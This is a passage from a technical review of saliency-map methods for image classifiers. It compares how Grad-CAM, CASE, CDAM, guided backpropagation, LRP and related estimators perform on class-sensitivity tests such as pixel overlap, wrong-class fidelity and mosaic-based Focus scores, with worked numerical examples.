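| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
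| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues retrained that network on CIFAR-100 from five random starts, and every method passed each time, so the result was not due to one particular training run. But it depended largely on the layer. When they computed the maps from the final normalisation layer, a few steps closer to the output, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

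They attribute this to sparsity. At the last convolution, fewer than 20 channels on average were active for a class, compared with several hundred in the other networks, and they suggest that these few channels are highly specific to the class. At the normalisation layer, around 1,050 channels were active.

A less flattering explanation is that the maps from the last convolution may differ between classes because they show a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolution has only 32 output channels, which the network joins to 1,888 channels from earlier layers before it classifies the image. A map made from the last convolution therefore leaves out almost all of the classifier's input, while a map made from the normalisation layer covers all of it. If this explanation is right, the failures at the normalisation layer are better evidence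 about Grad-CAM than the passes at the last convolution.

### How CASE removes shared evidence

CASE changes Grad-CAM's weights so that evidence shared with similar classes drops out. It first looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, using a table of its errors on held-out images. It then computes the gradient of the target's score with respect to the layer's activations, γ, and the average of the corresponding gradients for the three confused classes, γ̄. The next step subtracts the part of γ that points in the same direction as γ̄:

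γ⊥ = γ − ( ⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖² ) γ̄

Here ⟨γ, γ̄⟩ is the dot product and ‖γ̄‖ is the length of γ̄. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The remaining steps are the same as in Grad-CAM, except that the weights come from γ⊥.

Suppose the layer has two channels, one that responds to any fish and one that responds to the tench's olive colour. The gradient for "tench" is (3, 2), and the average gradient for three other fish, γ̄, is (2, 0). The dot product of the two is 6 and the squared length of γ̄ is 4, so CASE subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0), leaving (0, 2). The map now shows only where the picture is olive. It omits the general fish channel, although that channel contributes more to the tench logit per unit of activation (3) than the colour channel does (2).

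That is reasonable for explaining why the network chose tench over other fish, but it also makes CASE almost certain to do well on the overlap test. In a simple example, each of the two classes is the other's only contrast class. Let a and b be their gradients, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. After the projection, the gradients are a − cb and b − ca. Their dot product is −c(1 − c²) and each has length √(1 − c²), so the cosine between them is now −c. For example, two gradients with a cosine of 0.9 end up nearly opposite, at −0.9.

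The effect is weaker with three contrast classes, which don't always include the second most probable class. Still, that class will often be one that the network tends to confuse with the most probable class. CASE's low overlap is therefore largely a result of how the method works, and is of little use for judging whether the network uses the remaining evidence.

The projection can also remove nearly all of the gradient. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 CASE maps and found none in which the remaining gradient was shorter than one ten-thousandth of the original. That rules out empty gradients, but the threshold is so low that a gradient that had lost 99% of its length would pass. Its map could still look as bold as any other once rescaled for display.

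### What happens when the marked pixels are removed

Williamson and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which they hid the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. CASE and Grad-CAM produced similar average drops, with 0.205 and 0.192 on ConvNeXt, 0.116 and 0.113 on DenseNet, 0.141 and 0.136 on ResNet, and 0.132 and 0.133 on VGG. None of these differences was statistically significant. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM.

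CASE was weakest on VGG, where LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) both caused significantly larger drops. The paper's text lists Grad-CAM++ as a third method that beat CASE, but the table gives Grad-CAM++ a drop of 0.102, which would make it a significant win for CASE.

Williamson and colleagues explain the losses by suggesting that the most distinctive pixels may not be the most influential, since hiding a region that supports several classes may reduce confidence more than hiding the details that separate them. This is possible, but a drop in probability ought to favour CASE. Suppose a golden retriever's logit is 9 and a Labrador's is 8, which gives the golden retriever a probability of 73%. If hiding some pixels lowers both logits by 3, the probability stays at 73%, as long as all other classes remain far behind. If it lowers only the golden retriever's logit by 3, the probability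 falls to 12%. CASE should therefore clearly beat Grad-CAM on this measure if it isolates the distinctive evidence well, but it doesn't.

Williamson and colleagues also varied the number of contrast classes from 1 to 10 and found little effect on the overlap or the drop in confidence. They limit their claims to convolutional networks, and they did not compare CASE with other contrastive methods, such as contrastive LRP.

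### Problems with the overlap test

An estimator that assigns random scores would pass the test on every network, because two unrelated maps share 5% of their top pixels on average, far below the 50% threshold. A blank map can also pass, because its "top 5%" depends only on how the software breaks ties. This may have happened in the study. Williamson and colleagues write that Score-CAM's maps on ResNet often look identical for both classes or show nothing, yet Score-CAM passes there with a p-value below 0.0001.

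The paper describes its choice of a 50% threshold as lenient. The threshold is ten times the overlap expected by chance, and a method could pass with a median overlap of 45%, meaning that nearly half of the highlighted pixels stay the same when the class changes. With 800 images, such a median could easily produce a p-value below 0.0001, so the p-values don't show which methods passed narrowly. The paper's histograms of the overlaps are more useful for that. Mask size also matters, because comparing the top 15% of pixels raises the chance overlap to 15%.

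The Wilcoxon test is strictly a test of the median only if the overlaps are spread symmetrically around it. Suppose 60 images have an overlap of 55% and 40 have none. The median is 55%, so the method should fail. But the 40 negative differences from 50% are ten times as large as the positive ones, so they get all the highest ranks. Their ranks add up to 3,220, against 1,830 for the positive differences. The p-value is about 0.007, and the method passes. Overlaps could well split this way because the maps are so coarse. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and 5% of the picture is only about two and a half cells, so the two peaks tend to either coincide or miss each other.

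Failing the test doesn't prove that a method is insensitive either. Grad-CAM's 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. The values of 1 on ResNet and VGG are more informative, since a one-sided test produces them only when the overlaps lie mostly above 50%. Even so, a method with a 60% overlap is still sensitive to the class, since 40% of the top pixels moved when the class changed.

A more basic difficulty is that the two maps may be alike because both are correct. In a photograph of one dog, the two most probable classes may be golden retriever and Labrador, and the network will use the dog for both. Williamson and colleagues accept that maps for related classes, such as terrier and poodle, should differ less than maps for unrelated ones. But their test pools all pairs, so a method could fail because many of the pairs are similar classes. Reporting related and unrelated pairs separately would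 help.

Whether overlap between two classes' maps is a fault also depends on the question the maps are meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes pointwise questions, such as "why golden retriever?", from contrastive ones, such as "why golden retriever and not Labrador?". A map that highlights the whole dog is a good answer to the pointwise question but useless for the contrastive one. Grad-CAM is designed for pointwise questions, and CASE for contrastive ones.

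Choosing the lowest-scoring class avoids lookalikes, but the scores of both classes can still depend on the same pixels. The corgi may be what makes "black widow spider" so improbable. A correct signed map for the spider would then have strongly negative scores on the corgi, and with absolute values it would look much like the map for the corgi.

It is easier to say what the two maps should look like when the photograph shows two different objects, as in the two-object set of Brocki and colleagues. Their test also uses the network, by checking how well the map for one class predicts changes in the other class's logit.

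### Sanity checks that change the network

Researchers often mention class sensitivity together with the sanity checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which change the network while keeping the target class fixed. A test of class sensitivity instead compares different target classes in the same network.

In the first check, Adebayo and colleagues replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they compute a new map and compare it with the original. If the map stays much the same, it can't be showing what the network has learned. In the second check, they shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps don't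 depend on the relation between pictures and labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights.

After several blocks of the network had received random weights, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient maps. The Spearman correlation between absolute scores before and after randomization also stayed high. With signed scores, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so most of the change was in the signs, as in the four-patch example. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is.

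An estimator can pass a sanity check and still ignore the class. For example, the attention map changes if one randomises the weights of the transformer's blocks, but not if the target class changes. It would fail the label check in the 2024 set-up, where only the classification head was trained on the labels. Conversely, a program that draws a fixed random pattern for each class number, without using the network, would give a different map for every class but fail both sanity checks.

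The same methods often fail both kinds of test. When the last layer is linear, a class's logit depends on that layer only through the class's own weights. Explaining another class replaces these weights with that class's weights, and randomising the last layer replaces them with random ones. An estimator that hardly responds to the first change will therefore probably not respond much to the second.

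## Scoring class sensitivity with the map of the wrong class

Brocki and colleagues measure class sensitivity using pictures with two labelled objects. They make a map for each object and, rather than comparing the maps directly, test how well each one predicts changes in the logit for one of the objects. If the other object's map predicts those changes just as well, the estimator has ignored the target class.

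### The wrong-class test step by step

In the photograph of the tench and the golden retriever, suppose we record the tench logit throughout. The test then works like this:

1. Make the map for "tench" and compute its fidelity area as usual. This is the right-class area.
2. Make the map for "golden retriever".
3. Blur the pixels in the MIF and LIF orders of the retriever map, but still record the tench logit. The area between these curves is the wrong-class area.
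4. Subtract the wrong-class area from the right-class area. A large difference means that the estimator's success depends on having the right target.

The paper's example with these two animals is confusing because it records the retriever's logit but calls tench the right target. Elsewhere, the paper defines the right target as the class whose logit one records.

To see how to read the result, suppose a photograph has four patches that contribute additively to the tench logit: fish 4, water 1, grass 0 and dog −1. As in the earlier four-input example, the summed gap between the LIF and MIF outputs weights the contributions by 3, 1, −1 and −3, from the highest-ranked patch to the lowest.

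| Estimator | Order in the tench map | Order in the retriever map | Right-class gap | Wrong-class gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and signed | fish, water, grass, dog | dog, grass, water, fish | 16 | −16 | 32 |
| Same map for every class | fish, dog, water, grass | fish, dog, water, grass | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random scores | any | any | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 on average |

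A difference of zero can therefore mean either that the estimator gives the same map for every class or that its maps are noise. Telling these apart requires looking at the right-class gap.

The wrong-class gap can fall below zero, as it does for the correct map, because blurring in the retriever's order removes the dog first and the fish last. The gap can be negative even without counter-evidence. Suppose only the fish contributes to the tench logit, and an unsigned retriever map scores the dog high and everything else zero. The dog then ranks first, and the fish, water and grass tie for the lower three ranks. The average weight of those ranks is −1, so the gap is −4 on average.

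For the box version, Brocki and colleagues also compute the box sensitivity with the retriever map's scores and the changes in the tench logit, then subtract the result from the right-class box sensitivity.

Both versions assume that the two labels refer to different things. If both labels named the same object, a correct estimator would make nearly the same map for both, and the difference would be near zero. Brocki and colleagues therefore dropped pictures whose class names were too similar, judged by the cosine similarity of the name vectors.

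This filter compares the names of the classes and ignores where the objects are in the picture. "Suit" and "bow tie" are separate ImageNet classes, but a network may well use the bow tie as evidence for the suit. Pictures like this reduce the difference even for a perfect estimator, so we don't know the best possible score on the two-object set.

### Results for the ten estimators

Brocki and colleagues report the right-class areas and the differences. The table below adds two columns calculated from these figures: the wrong-class area, which is the right-class area minus the difference, and the ratio of the difference to the right-class area.

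| Estimator | Difference in fidelity area | Wrong-class area (arithmetic) | Ratio (arithmetic) | Difference in box sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 823 | 4 | 1.00 | 13.4 |
| CDAM | 739 | −107 | 1.17 | 14.6 |
| Integrated CDAM | 708 | −39 | 1.06 | 14.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 681 | −38 | 1.06 | 9.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 540 | 34 | 0.94 | 7.6 |
| Input × Gradient | 433 | 6 | 0.99 | 3.4 |
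| Relevance propagation | 293 | 350 | 0.46 | 6.6 |
| Partial LRP | 3 | 345 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Attention map | 0 | 393 | 0 | −0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | −11 | 7 | not meaningful | −0.1 |

The ratio is useful because the difference mixes correctness with class sensitivity. Input × Gradient has a much smaller difference than Smooth CDAM, but mainly because its right-class area is smaller. Both methods have a ratio near 1, which means that the wrong-class map is practically useless for predicting the recorded logit. A ratio near 0 means that the wrong-class map predicts the logit as well as the right-class map does, and a ratio above 1 means that it ranks the pixels partly in reverse.

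This test is worth running in addition to the correctness benchmark because it can separate methods that the benchmark scores equally. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation both have a right-class area of 643. When the map is for the wrong class, Grad-CAM's area is −38, but relevance propagation's is 350, more than half of its right-class area.

Partial LRP's area barely falls with the wrong class's map, from 348 to 345. The attention map's area doesn't change, as expected, because the map doesn't use the target class. SmoothGrad's difference is also near zero, but its right-class area is −4, so it had no correctness to lose. Dividing its wrong-class area of −11 by −4 would give 2.75, the highest ratio in the table, which is absurd. The test therefore can't show whether SmoothGrad is class-sensitive.

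The right-class areas on the random set give some independent support. Most of those pictures presumably have one main object, so marking every object should reduce an estimator's area less there than on the two-object set. The fidelity area is smaller on the two-object set than on the random set by 49% for the attention map, 48% for partial LRP and 33% for relevance propagation. For CDAM and its variants, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, the change is between −12% and +1%. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the three estimators with the largest drops also have the lowest ratios.

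### Which estimators the claim fits

The abstract's claim that existing estimators may lack class sensitivity holds fully for the attention map and partial LRP, and partly for relevance propagation. It doesn't hold for Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or Input × Gradient, at least on pictures with two different objects.

In Brocki and colleagues' table, three of the other existing estimators do better than relevance propagation, which has a difference of only 293. Their claim may be so broad because they introduce relevance propagation as the most class-discriminative method they know of for vision transformers. If it were, its weak result would suggest that the other existing estimators do no better.

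Their discussion of the results leaves out Grad-CAM. They write that the three forms of CDAM "clearly outperform" the other methods, then list Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and relevance propagation as the next best. Grad-CAM, at 681, ranks above all three and only 27 points below Integrated CDAM. The omission is odd, since elsewhere they describe Grad-CAM as sensitive to the target class and suggest it shares this property with CDAM because both work on high-level features.

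The tables have no confidence intervals, so a gap of 27 points is hard to judge. The attention results give limited evidence of the noise in the box test. The two attention maps are identical, so their scores would differ by exactly 0 if both were tested with the same squares. The reported difference is −0.2, which suggests that Brocki and colleagues drew new squares for each map and that this alone can shift the result by a few tenths. CDAM leads Grad-CAM on the box test by at least 4.0, which is far more than that. But the −0.2 reflects only the choice of squares, and a different sample of pictures could shift the results more.

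The visual examples also conflict with the table. In a picture of a burger and a hot dog, Brocki and colleagues see no change in the maps from partial LRP, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients when the target changes, and they write that the measurements support this impression. They do for partial LRP, but the ratios of 0.99 for Input × Gradient and 0.94 for Integrated Gradients contradict it.

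The likely reason is that people don't notice sign changes in a fine pattern. If neighbouring pixels score 1, −1, 1 and −1 for the burger and −1, 1, −1 and 1 for the hot dog, both maps look like the same speckled texture, although the ranking has reversed. This explanation also fits the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues, where randomising the top layers mainly changed the signs of these two methods' scores.

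### Mosaics and the Focus score

Photographs with two well-separated objects are rare, but one can make as many as needed by placing pictures side by side. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, build mosaics of four pictures in a 2 × 2 grid. Two of the pictures show the target class and the other two show other classes. They then compute the Focus score, which is the share of the positive importance that falls on the two target pictures:

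Focus = (positive scores on the two target pictures) / (positive scores on the whole mosaic)

An estimator that spreads its scores at random gets 0.5, because the target pictures fill half of the mosaic. Unlike the removal tests, this test leaves every pixel of the four pictures intact, so only the borders between them are unnatural. It also doesn't need outlines of the objects, and it doesn't penalize the estimator if the network uses the background of a target picture.

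Arias-Duart and colleagues checked the score on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 with the trained network and 0.49 with a fully random one. Randomising only the top layer lowered the score to about 0.5. Scores were higher when the two target pictures were next to each other, perhaps because importance can then spill over a border without leaving the target area. The team therefore placed the pictures at random.

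These are the average scores on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics for three convolutional networks:

| Estimator | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The LRP in this table is a version for convolutional networks, not the partial LRP of the 2024 study. Grad-CAM does well in both studies, but Integrated Gradients does not. Arias-Duart and colleagues call its explanations class-agnostic, whereas its ratio in the wrong-class test is 0.94.

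The networks differ, but how the tests treat negative scores may explain much of the conflict. Suppose the pixels of a target picture score 3, −2, 3 and −2, and those of another picture score 2, −3, 2 and −3. The sums are 2 and −2, so the box test would separate the two pictures well. The Focus score sets negative values to zero before adding, which leaves 6 and 4 and gives only 6/10, or 0.6, about what Integrated Gradients gets on ResNet-18.

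*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extends the Focus score to cover negative importance. It treats positive importance on the target pictures as true positives and negative importance on the non-target pictures as true negatives, and defines false positives and false negatives accordingly. It then uses these to compute the usual measures for classifiers. Precision is the original Focus score, and specificity is the share of importance on the non-target pictures that is negative.

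Integrated Gradients still scored near 0.5 on most of these measures. This would be expected if speckle is the problem, because Fresz and colleagues also separate the positive pixels from the negative ones before adding. In the example above, precision and specificity are both 0.6. Detecting the difference between 2 and −2 requires adding up neighbouring pixels before looking at the sign.

A low score on a mosaic doesn't always mean the estimator is wrong. In one example from Arias-Duart and colleagues, the target was "peacock" and the other two pictures showed iguanas. Grad-CAM put some importance on the round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers, and the Focus score was 0.49. In another mosaic, where that scale was hardly visible, the score was 0.82. The network may treat the scale as evidence for a peacock, in which case the map is correct. Arias-Duart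 and colleagues use such low scores to look for biases in the network.

A high score can also mislead. Fresz and colleagues point out that an estimator that marks a single pixel in a target picture gets a perfect score, even though that is uninformative.

### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game is a stricter version in which every picture in the grid has a different class. The researcher explains each of these classes in turn and computes the share of positive importance that falls in the right cell:

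Lᵢ = (positive scores in cell i) / (positive scores in the whole grid)

An even spread of importance over a 2 × 2 grid gives 0.25. Rao, Böhle and Schiele ran this test on a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They used only pictures the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

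At the level of input pixels, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient put positive importance outside the right cell almost as readily as inside it. Grad-CAM, computed at the last layer as usual, did well. But the other two methods did about as well when applied to the last layer, and Grad-CAM did very badly when moved to an early layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from using the last layer. By then the network has already mostly found the objects, and the estimator only has to explain the classification head.

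The same point applies to the 2024 results, where the four estimators with the largest differences in the wrong-class test, Grad-CAM and the three forms of CDAM, all stop at the last transformer block. CDAM is essentially Input × Gradient applied to the tokens entering that block, and Integrated CDAM is Integrated Gradients applied there. Moving Input × Gradient from the pixels to these tokens raises the difference from 433 to 739, and moving Integrated Gradients raises it from 540 to 708. Part of this increase may also come from ranking whole patches instead of single pixels. Brocki and colleagues state that CDAM explains the head and the last block, not necessarily the whole transformer, so it gives a less complete answer to a user who wants to know which pixels mattered to the whole network.

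Rao and colleagues also found that the pixel-level maps contained more class information than their scores reflected. They blurred the finished maps of Integrated Gradients so that positive and negative specks cancelled out. With a wide enough blur, these maps scored higher than Grad-CAM's last-layer maps on VGG-11. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same grids, and the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. This supports the explanation that speckle lowers the Focus score of Integrated Gradients.

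Blurring improved Input × Gradient on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which centres the values inside a network around zero and so scrambles the signs that Input × Gradient relies on. When they tested a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped.

### Blocking the flow of information between cells

As with the peacock and the iguana, importance assigned to the wrong cell may be correct. Rao and colleagues show a grid in which the features of one dog influence the logit for another dog of a different breed. They therefore designed a variant, DiFull, that prevents such influence by passing each cell through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own classification head. The logit for the top-left picture then depends only on the top-left cell, so any importance elsewhere is a mistake. They also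 put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners to catch estimators that mark everything that resembles the target as important.

Grad-CAM did worse here than on the ordinary grid because it marked both pictures of the repeated class. It did so because it averages the gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel that responds to fish has the value 2 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, but only the top-left cell is connected to the logit. The gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, so the average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this average and gives each fish a score of 0.5. LayerCAM multiplies each position by its own gradient, so it gives the top-left fish a score of 2 and the bottom-right fish a score of 0.

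This is a failure of correctness, but not of class sensitivity. Grad-CAM highlighted the right class in both corners but didn't show which of the two fish the logit depended on.

The gradient-based methods had almost perfect scores on DiFull, since a pixel with no connection to a logit has a gradient of exactly zero. Even guided backpropagation did well, though its maps hardly changed with the target class in any of the direct comparisons. Changing the target in DiFull also changes which cell is connected, so the network's connections confine the map to the right cell whether or not the method is sensitive to class. DiFull is therefore good for catching definite errors, but a high score on it is no evidence of class sensitivity. Results were much the same on DiPart, a milder variant in which each cell keeps its own head but the convolutions can reach across the borders.

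### Mosaics for vision transformers

The position vectors of a vision transformer usually fit only one image size, so *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) shrinks the mosaics. It uses 250 grids of 2 × 2 pictures, scaled from 448 × 448 down to 224 × 224 pixels. Each picture is then only 112 pixels wide, so the objects are smaller than in the model's normal input, which removes some of the advantage of using undamaged pictures.

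*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reports grid results for four vision transformers, including a DINO model that is larger than the 2024 study's and has 16 × 16 pixel patches. On that model, Input × Gradient and SmoothGrad scored 33%, Integrated Gradients 37%, and the paper's own method 51%. A method that works on similar principles to the 2024 study's relevance propagation, and was developed by the same researchers as that method, scored 50%. This order is roughly the reverse of that in the wrong-class test, where Integrated Gradients scored well above relevance propagation.

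The measure may again be responsible. The score is usually the share of positive importance in the right cell, as in *How to Probe* (2025), and speckled maps do badly on it. Wróbel and colleagues describe their version as checking whether the highest-scoring location falls in the right region, which would make a speckled map's score depend on one extreme pixel. Neither version credits correctly placed negative scores. Wróbel and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM in their comparison, so it can't confirm the 2024 result for that method.

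### Why Grad-CAM passes here and fails the overlap test

Grad-CAM has a ratio of 1.06 in the wrong-class test and the best average Focus score, but it failed Williamson and colleagues' top-pixel overlap test on three of four convolutional networks. The studies differ in their networks, measures and pairs of classes.

The type of network is probably not the main reason. The 2024 study used a transformer, but Arias-Duart and colleagues obtained Focus scores of 0.84 and 0.88 for Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, which belong to two of the families on which the method failed the overlap test. Resolution could still play a part, since Grad-CAM uses a 28 × 28 grid on the transformer and a 7 × 7 grid on a ResNet-50.

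The measures can also disagree about the same pair of maps. The overlap test uses only the top 5% of pixels, so two maps that agree on those but rank all the others in opposite orders have an overlap of 100%, even though their fidelity areas would differ greatly. Mosaic tests are easier to pass, because a map can mark any part of the right picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a related test that counts a hit if any of a map's highest-scoring pixels lies on the object. This favours coarse maps, whose large uniform areas may contain thousands of pixels tied for the highest score. Averaging every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels brought the leading methods closer together, though Grad-CAM was still among the best on a ResNet-50.

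Which classes are paired probably matters most. In the overlap test, the two classes often look alike and are both plausible labels for a single object, whereas the two-object set and most random mosaics pair classes that are easy to tell apart.

Fresz and colleagues come closest to isolating this factor because they changed the classes while keeping the network and the measure the same. They built one set of mosaics from tabby cats and sports cars, and another from Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look very similar. On a ResNet-50, precision was much lower for the dogs. The scores of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were also highly correlated across the dog mosaics, which they interpret as a possible joint failure. Since quite different methods failed on the same mosaics, at least part of the cause is probably in the network, which may use the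 same features for both breeds.

So Grad-CAM can separate a fish from a dog but often can't separate two breeds of dog, and some of the overlap between the breeds' maps likely describes the network correctly. Running the overlap test on the two-object set would show how much of the conflict remains when both tests use the same pairs of classes.

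## How an estimator's own rules remove the class signal

The spread of results in the wrong-class test must come from how the estimators compute their scores, since all ten explained the same network on the same pictures. Two breeds of dog may get similar maps because the network uses the same features for both, but that can't explain why the estimators' results differ.

### Attention maps have no class term

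In each attention head, the attention map gives patch i the weight

Aᵢ = softmaxᵢ( q · kᵢ / √d )

where q is the class token's query, kᵢ is the patch's key and d is the length of both vectors. The target class doesn't appear in the formula, and neither do the weights of the classification head. We therefore know without any experiment that the map is the same for every class.

CDAM adds the class by differentiating the target logit. Let Tᵢⱼ be the j-th number in the vector of patch i as it enters the last attention layer, and let f_c be the logit of class c. The score is

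S(i, c) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × ∂f_c / ∂Tᵢⱼ

If the logit were a linear function of the tokens, this would be the exact contribution of patch i. For a real transformer, it is a first-order estimate.

The formula contains no attention weights, yet Brocki and colleagues describe CDAM as attention scaled by relevance to the class. The reason is easiest to see in a single attention head without bias terms, which adds up the value vectors of all tokens, each multiplied by its attention weight Aᵢ. Let rᵢ be the rate at which the logit rises as we add more of patch i's value vector to this sum. The patch affects the logit through its value vector, which contributes Aᵢ × rᵢ, and through its key, which changes the attention weights.

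If tokens affected the class score only through their value vectors, CDAM would equal attention times relevance. Suppose the fish and the dog each get an attention weight of 0.4 and the water gets 0.2. For "tench", the relevance r is 2 for the fish, −1 for the dog and 0 for the water. For "golden retriever", r is −1 for the fish, 2 for the dog and 0 for the water.

| Map | Fish | Dog | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
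| Attention, either class | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| CDAM for "tench" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| CDAM for "golden retriever" | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The route through the keys complicates this. In all of Brocki and colleagues' tests, patches with zero attention also had a CDAM score of zero. They inferred that everything not proportional to the attention weight must vanish or cancel, but they say they have no theoretical argument for this.

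The derivative of the softmax supplies part of the missing argument. Write sᵢ for q · kᵢ / √d and r̄ for the average of r over all tokens, weighted by attention. Working out both routes gives

S(i, c) = Aᵢ × [ rᵢ + sᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ]

The key's part of the score also has the factor Aᵢ, so a patch with almost no attention scores near zero even if that part is otherwise large. The observation therefore follows from the algebra. It doesn't show that the key's part is negligible, so "attention times relevance" remains an approximation. With several heads, CDAM sums one such product per head, and the result is no longer the average attention multiplied by a single number.

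The other two variants average this calculation. Smooth CDAM adds random noise to the tokens n times and computes

S_smooth(i, c) = (1/n) Σₖ Σⱼ T′ᵢⱼ × ∂f_c(T′) / ∂T′ᵢⱼ

where T′ is the k-th noisy copy. Integrated CDAM scales the tokens up from zero in n steps:

S_int(i, c) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × (1/n) Σₖ ∂f_c(kT/n) / ∂Tᵢⱼ

With the class term added, the difference in fidelity area between the right and the wrong class rose from 0 to 739.

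All three variants explain only the last block and the head. Before that block, the class token has collected information from the patches in eleven earlier blocks, and a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, carries that information past the last attention layer. No patch score in a CDAM map includes that information. If it contained most of the evidence for "tench", the map could show the fish weakly even though the network relied heavily on it.

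### Guided backpropagation recovers the picture

Guided backpropagation does differentiate the target logit, but its maps hardly change with the class. The reason lies in how it treats ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero and follows most layers of the convolutional networks in these studies. Let y be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and g the gradient that arrives there on the way back. The methods differ in when they let g through:

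| Method | Lets g through if | Result for y = (1, 1, −1) and g = (2, −3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | y is positive | (2, −3, 0) |
| DeconvNet | g is positive | (2, 0, 4) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (2, 0, 0) |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed guided backpropagation in a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of which logit is being explained.

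The proof treats each filter and each small piece of the picture as a vector. A filter responds to a piece if the two point in roughly the same direction, so the average of many random filters that respond points along the piece itself. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights in the target logit to zero, then adds up these filters, each multiplied by its weight. With many filters, only the average of the remaining weights matters, and this average is about the same for every class. The plain gradient keeps the negative weights, which are as common as the positive ones, so the filters cancel and leave noise that depends on the class.

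Local connections also matter, because a small filter covers few pixels, so fewer filters are needed to average out the noise. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet produces noise in the simple network but starts to recover the picture once the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

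The argument is weaker for trained networks. Nie and colleagues found that the weights entering two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had very similar histograms. They inferred that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for every neuron in that layer, and therefore for any mixture of them. But two neurons with the same histogram can have their large weights on different inputs, so the inference is plausible but not proved.

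Their experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. They compared the maps of two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and the average distance between the two maps was much larger for gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and gave its fully connected layers random weights. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same, although the network could no longer classify images. They then altered a picture of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

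Deng and colleagues tested a different backward rule. They trained each layer of an inverse network to reconstruct that layer's input from the signal above it, and kept the ReLU condition on y but not the one on g. The maps changed with the class, which fits the theory, but so much else in the rule is new that we can't attribute the change to the missing condition alone.

### Backward rules that converge on one map

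A different mechanism affects excitation backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and one common form of LRP. These methods use the z⁺-rule, which passes relevance from neuron j back to the neurons i that feed it in proportion to their positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢ w⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖ w⁺ₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and w⁺ᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron j, or zero if that weight is negative. For a given picture, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The target class determines only the starting vector of the backward pass.

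Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that a long chain of such multiplications sends every starting vector in the same direction. Take a network in which each layer multiplies the relevance by

M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

and let "tench" start from (1, 0) and "golden retriever" from (0, 1). The cosine similarity in the last column is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 if they point the same way.

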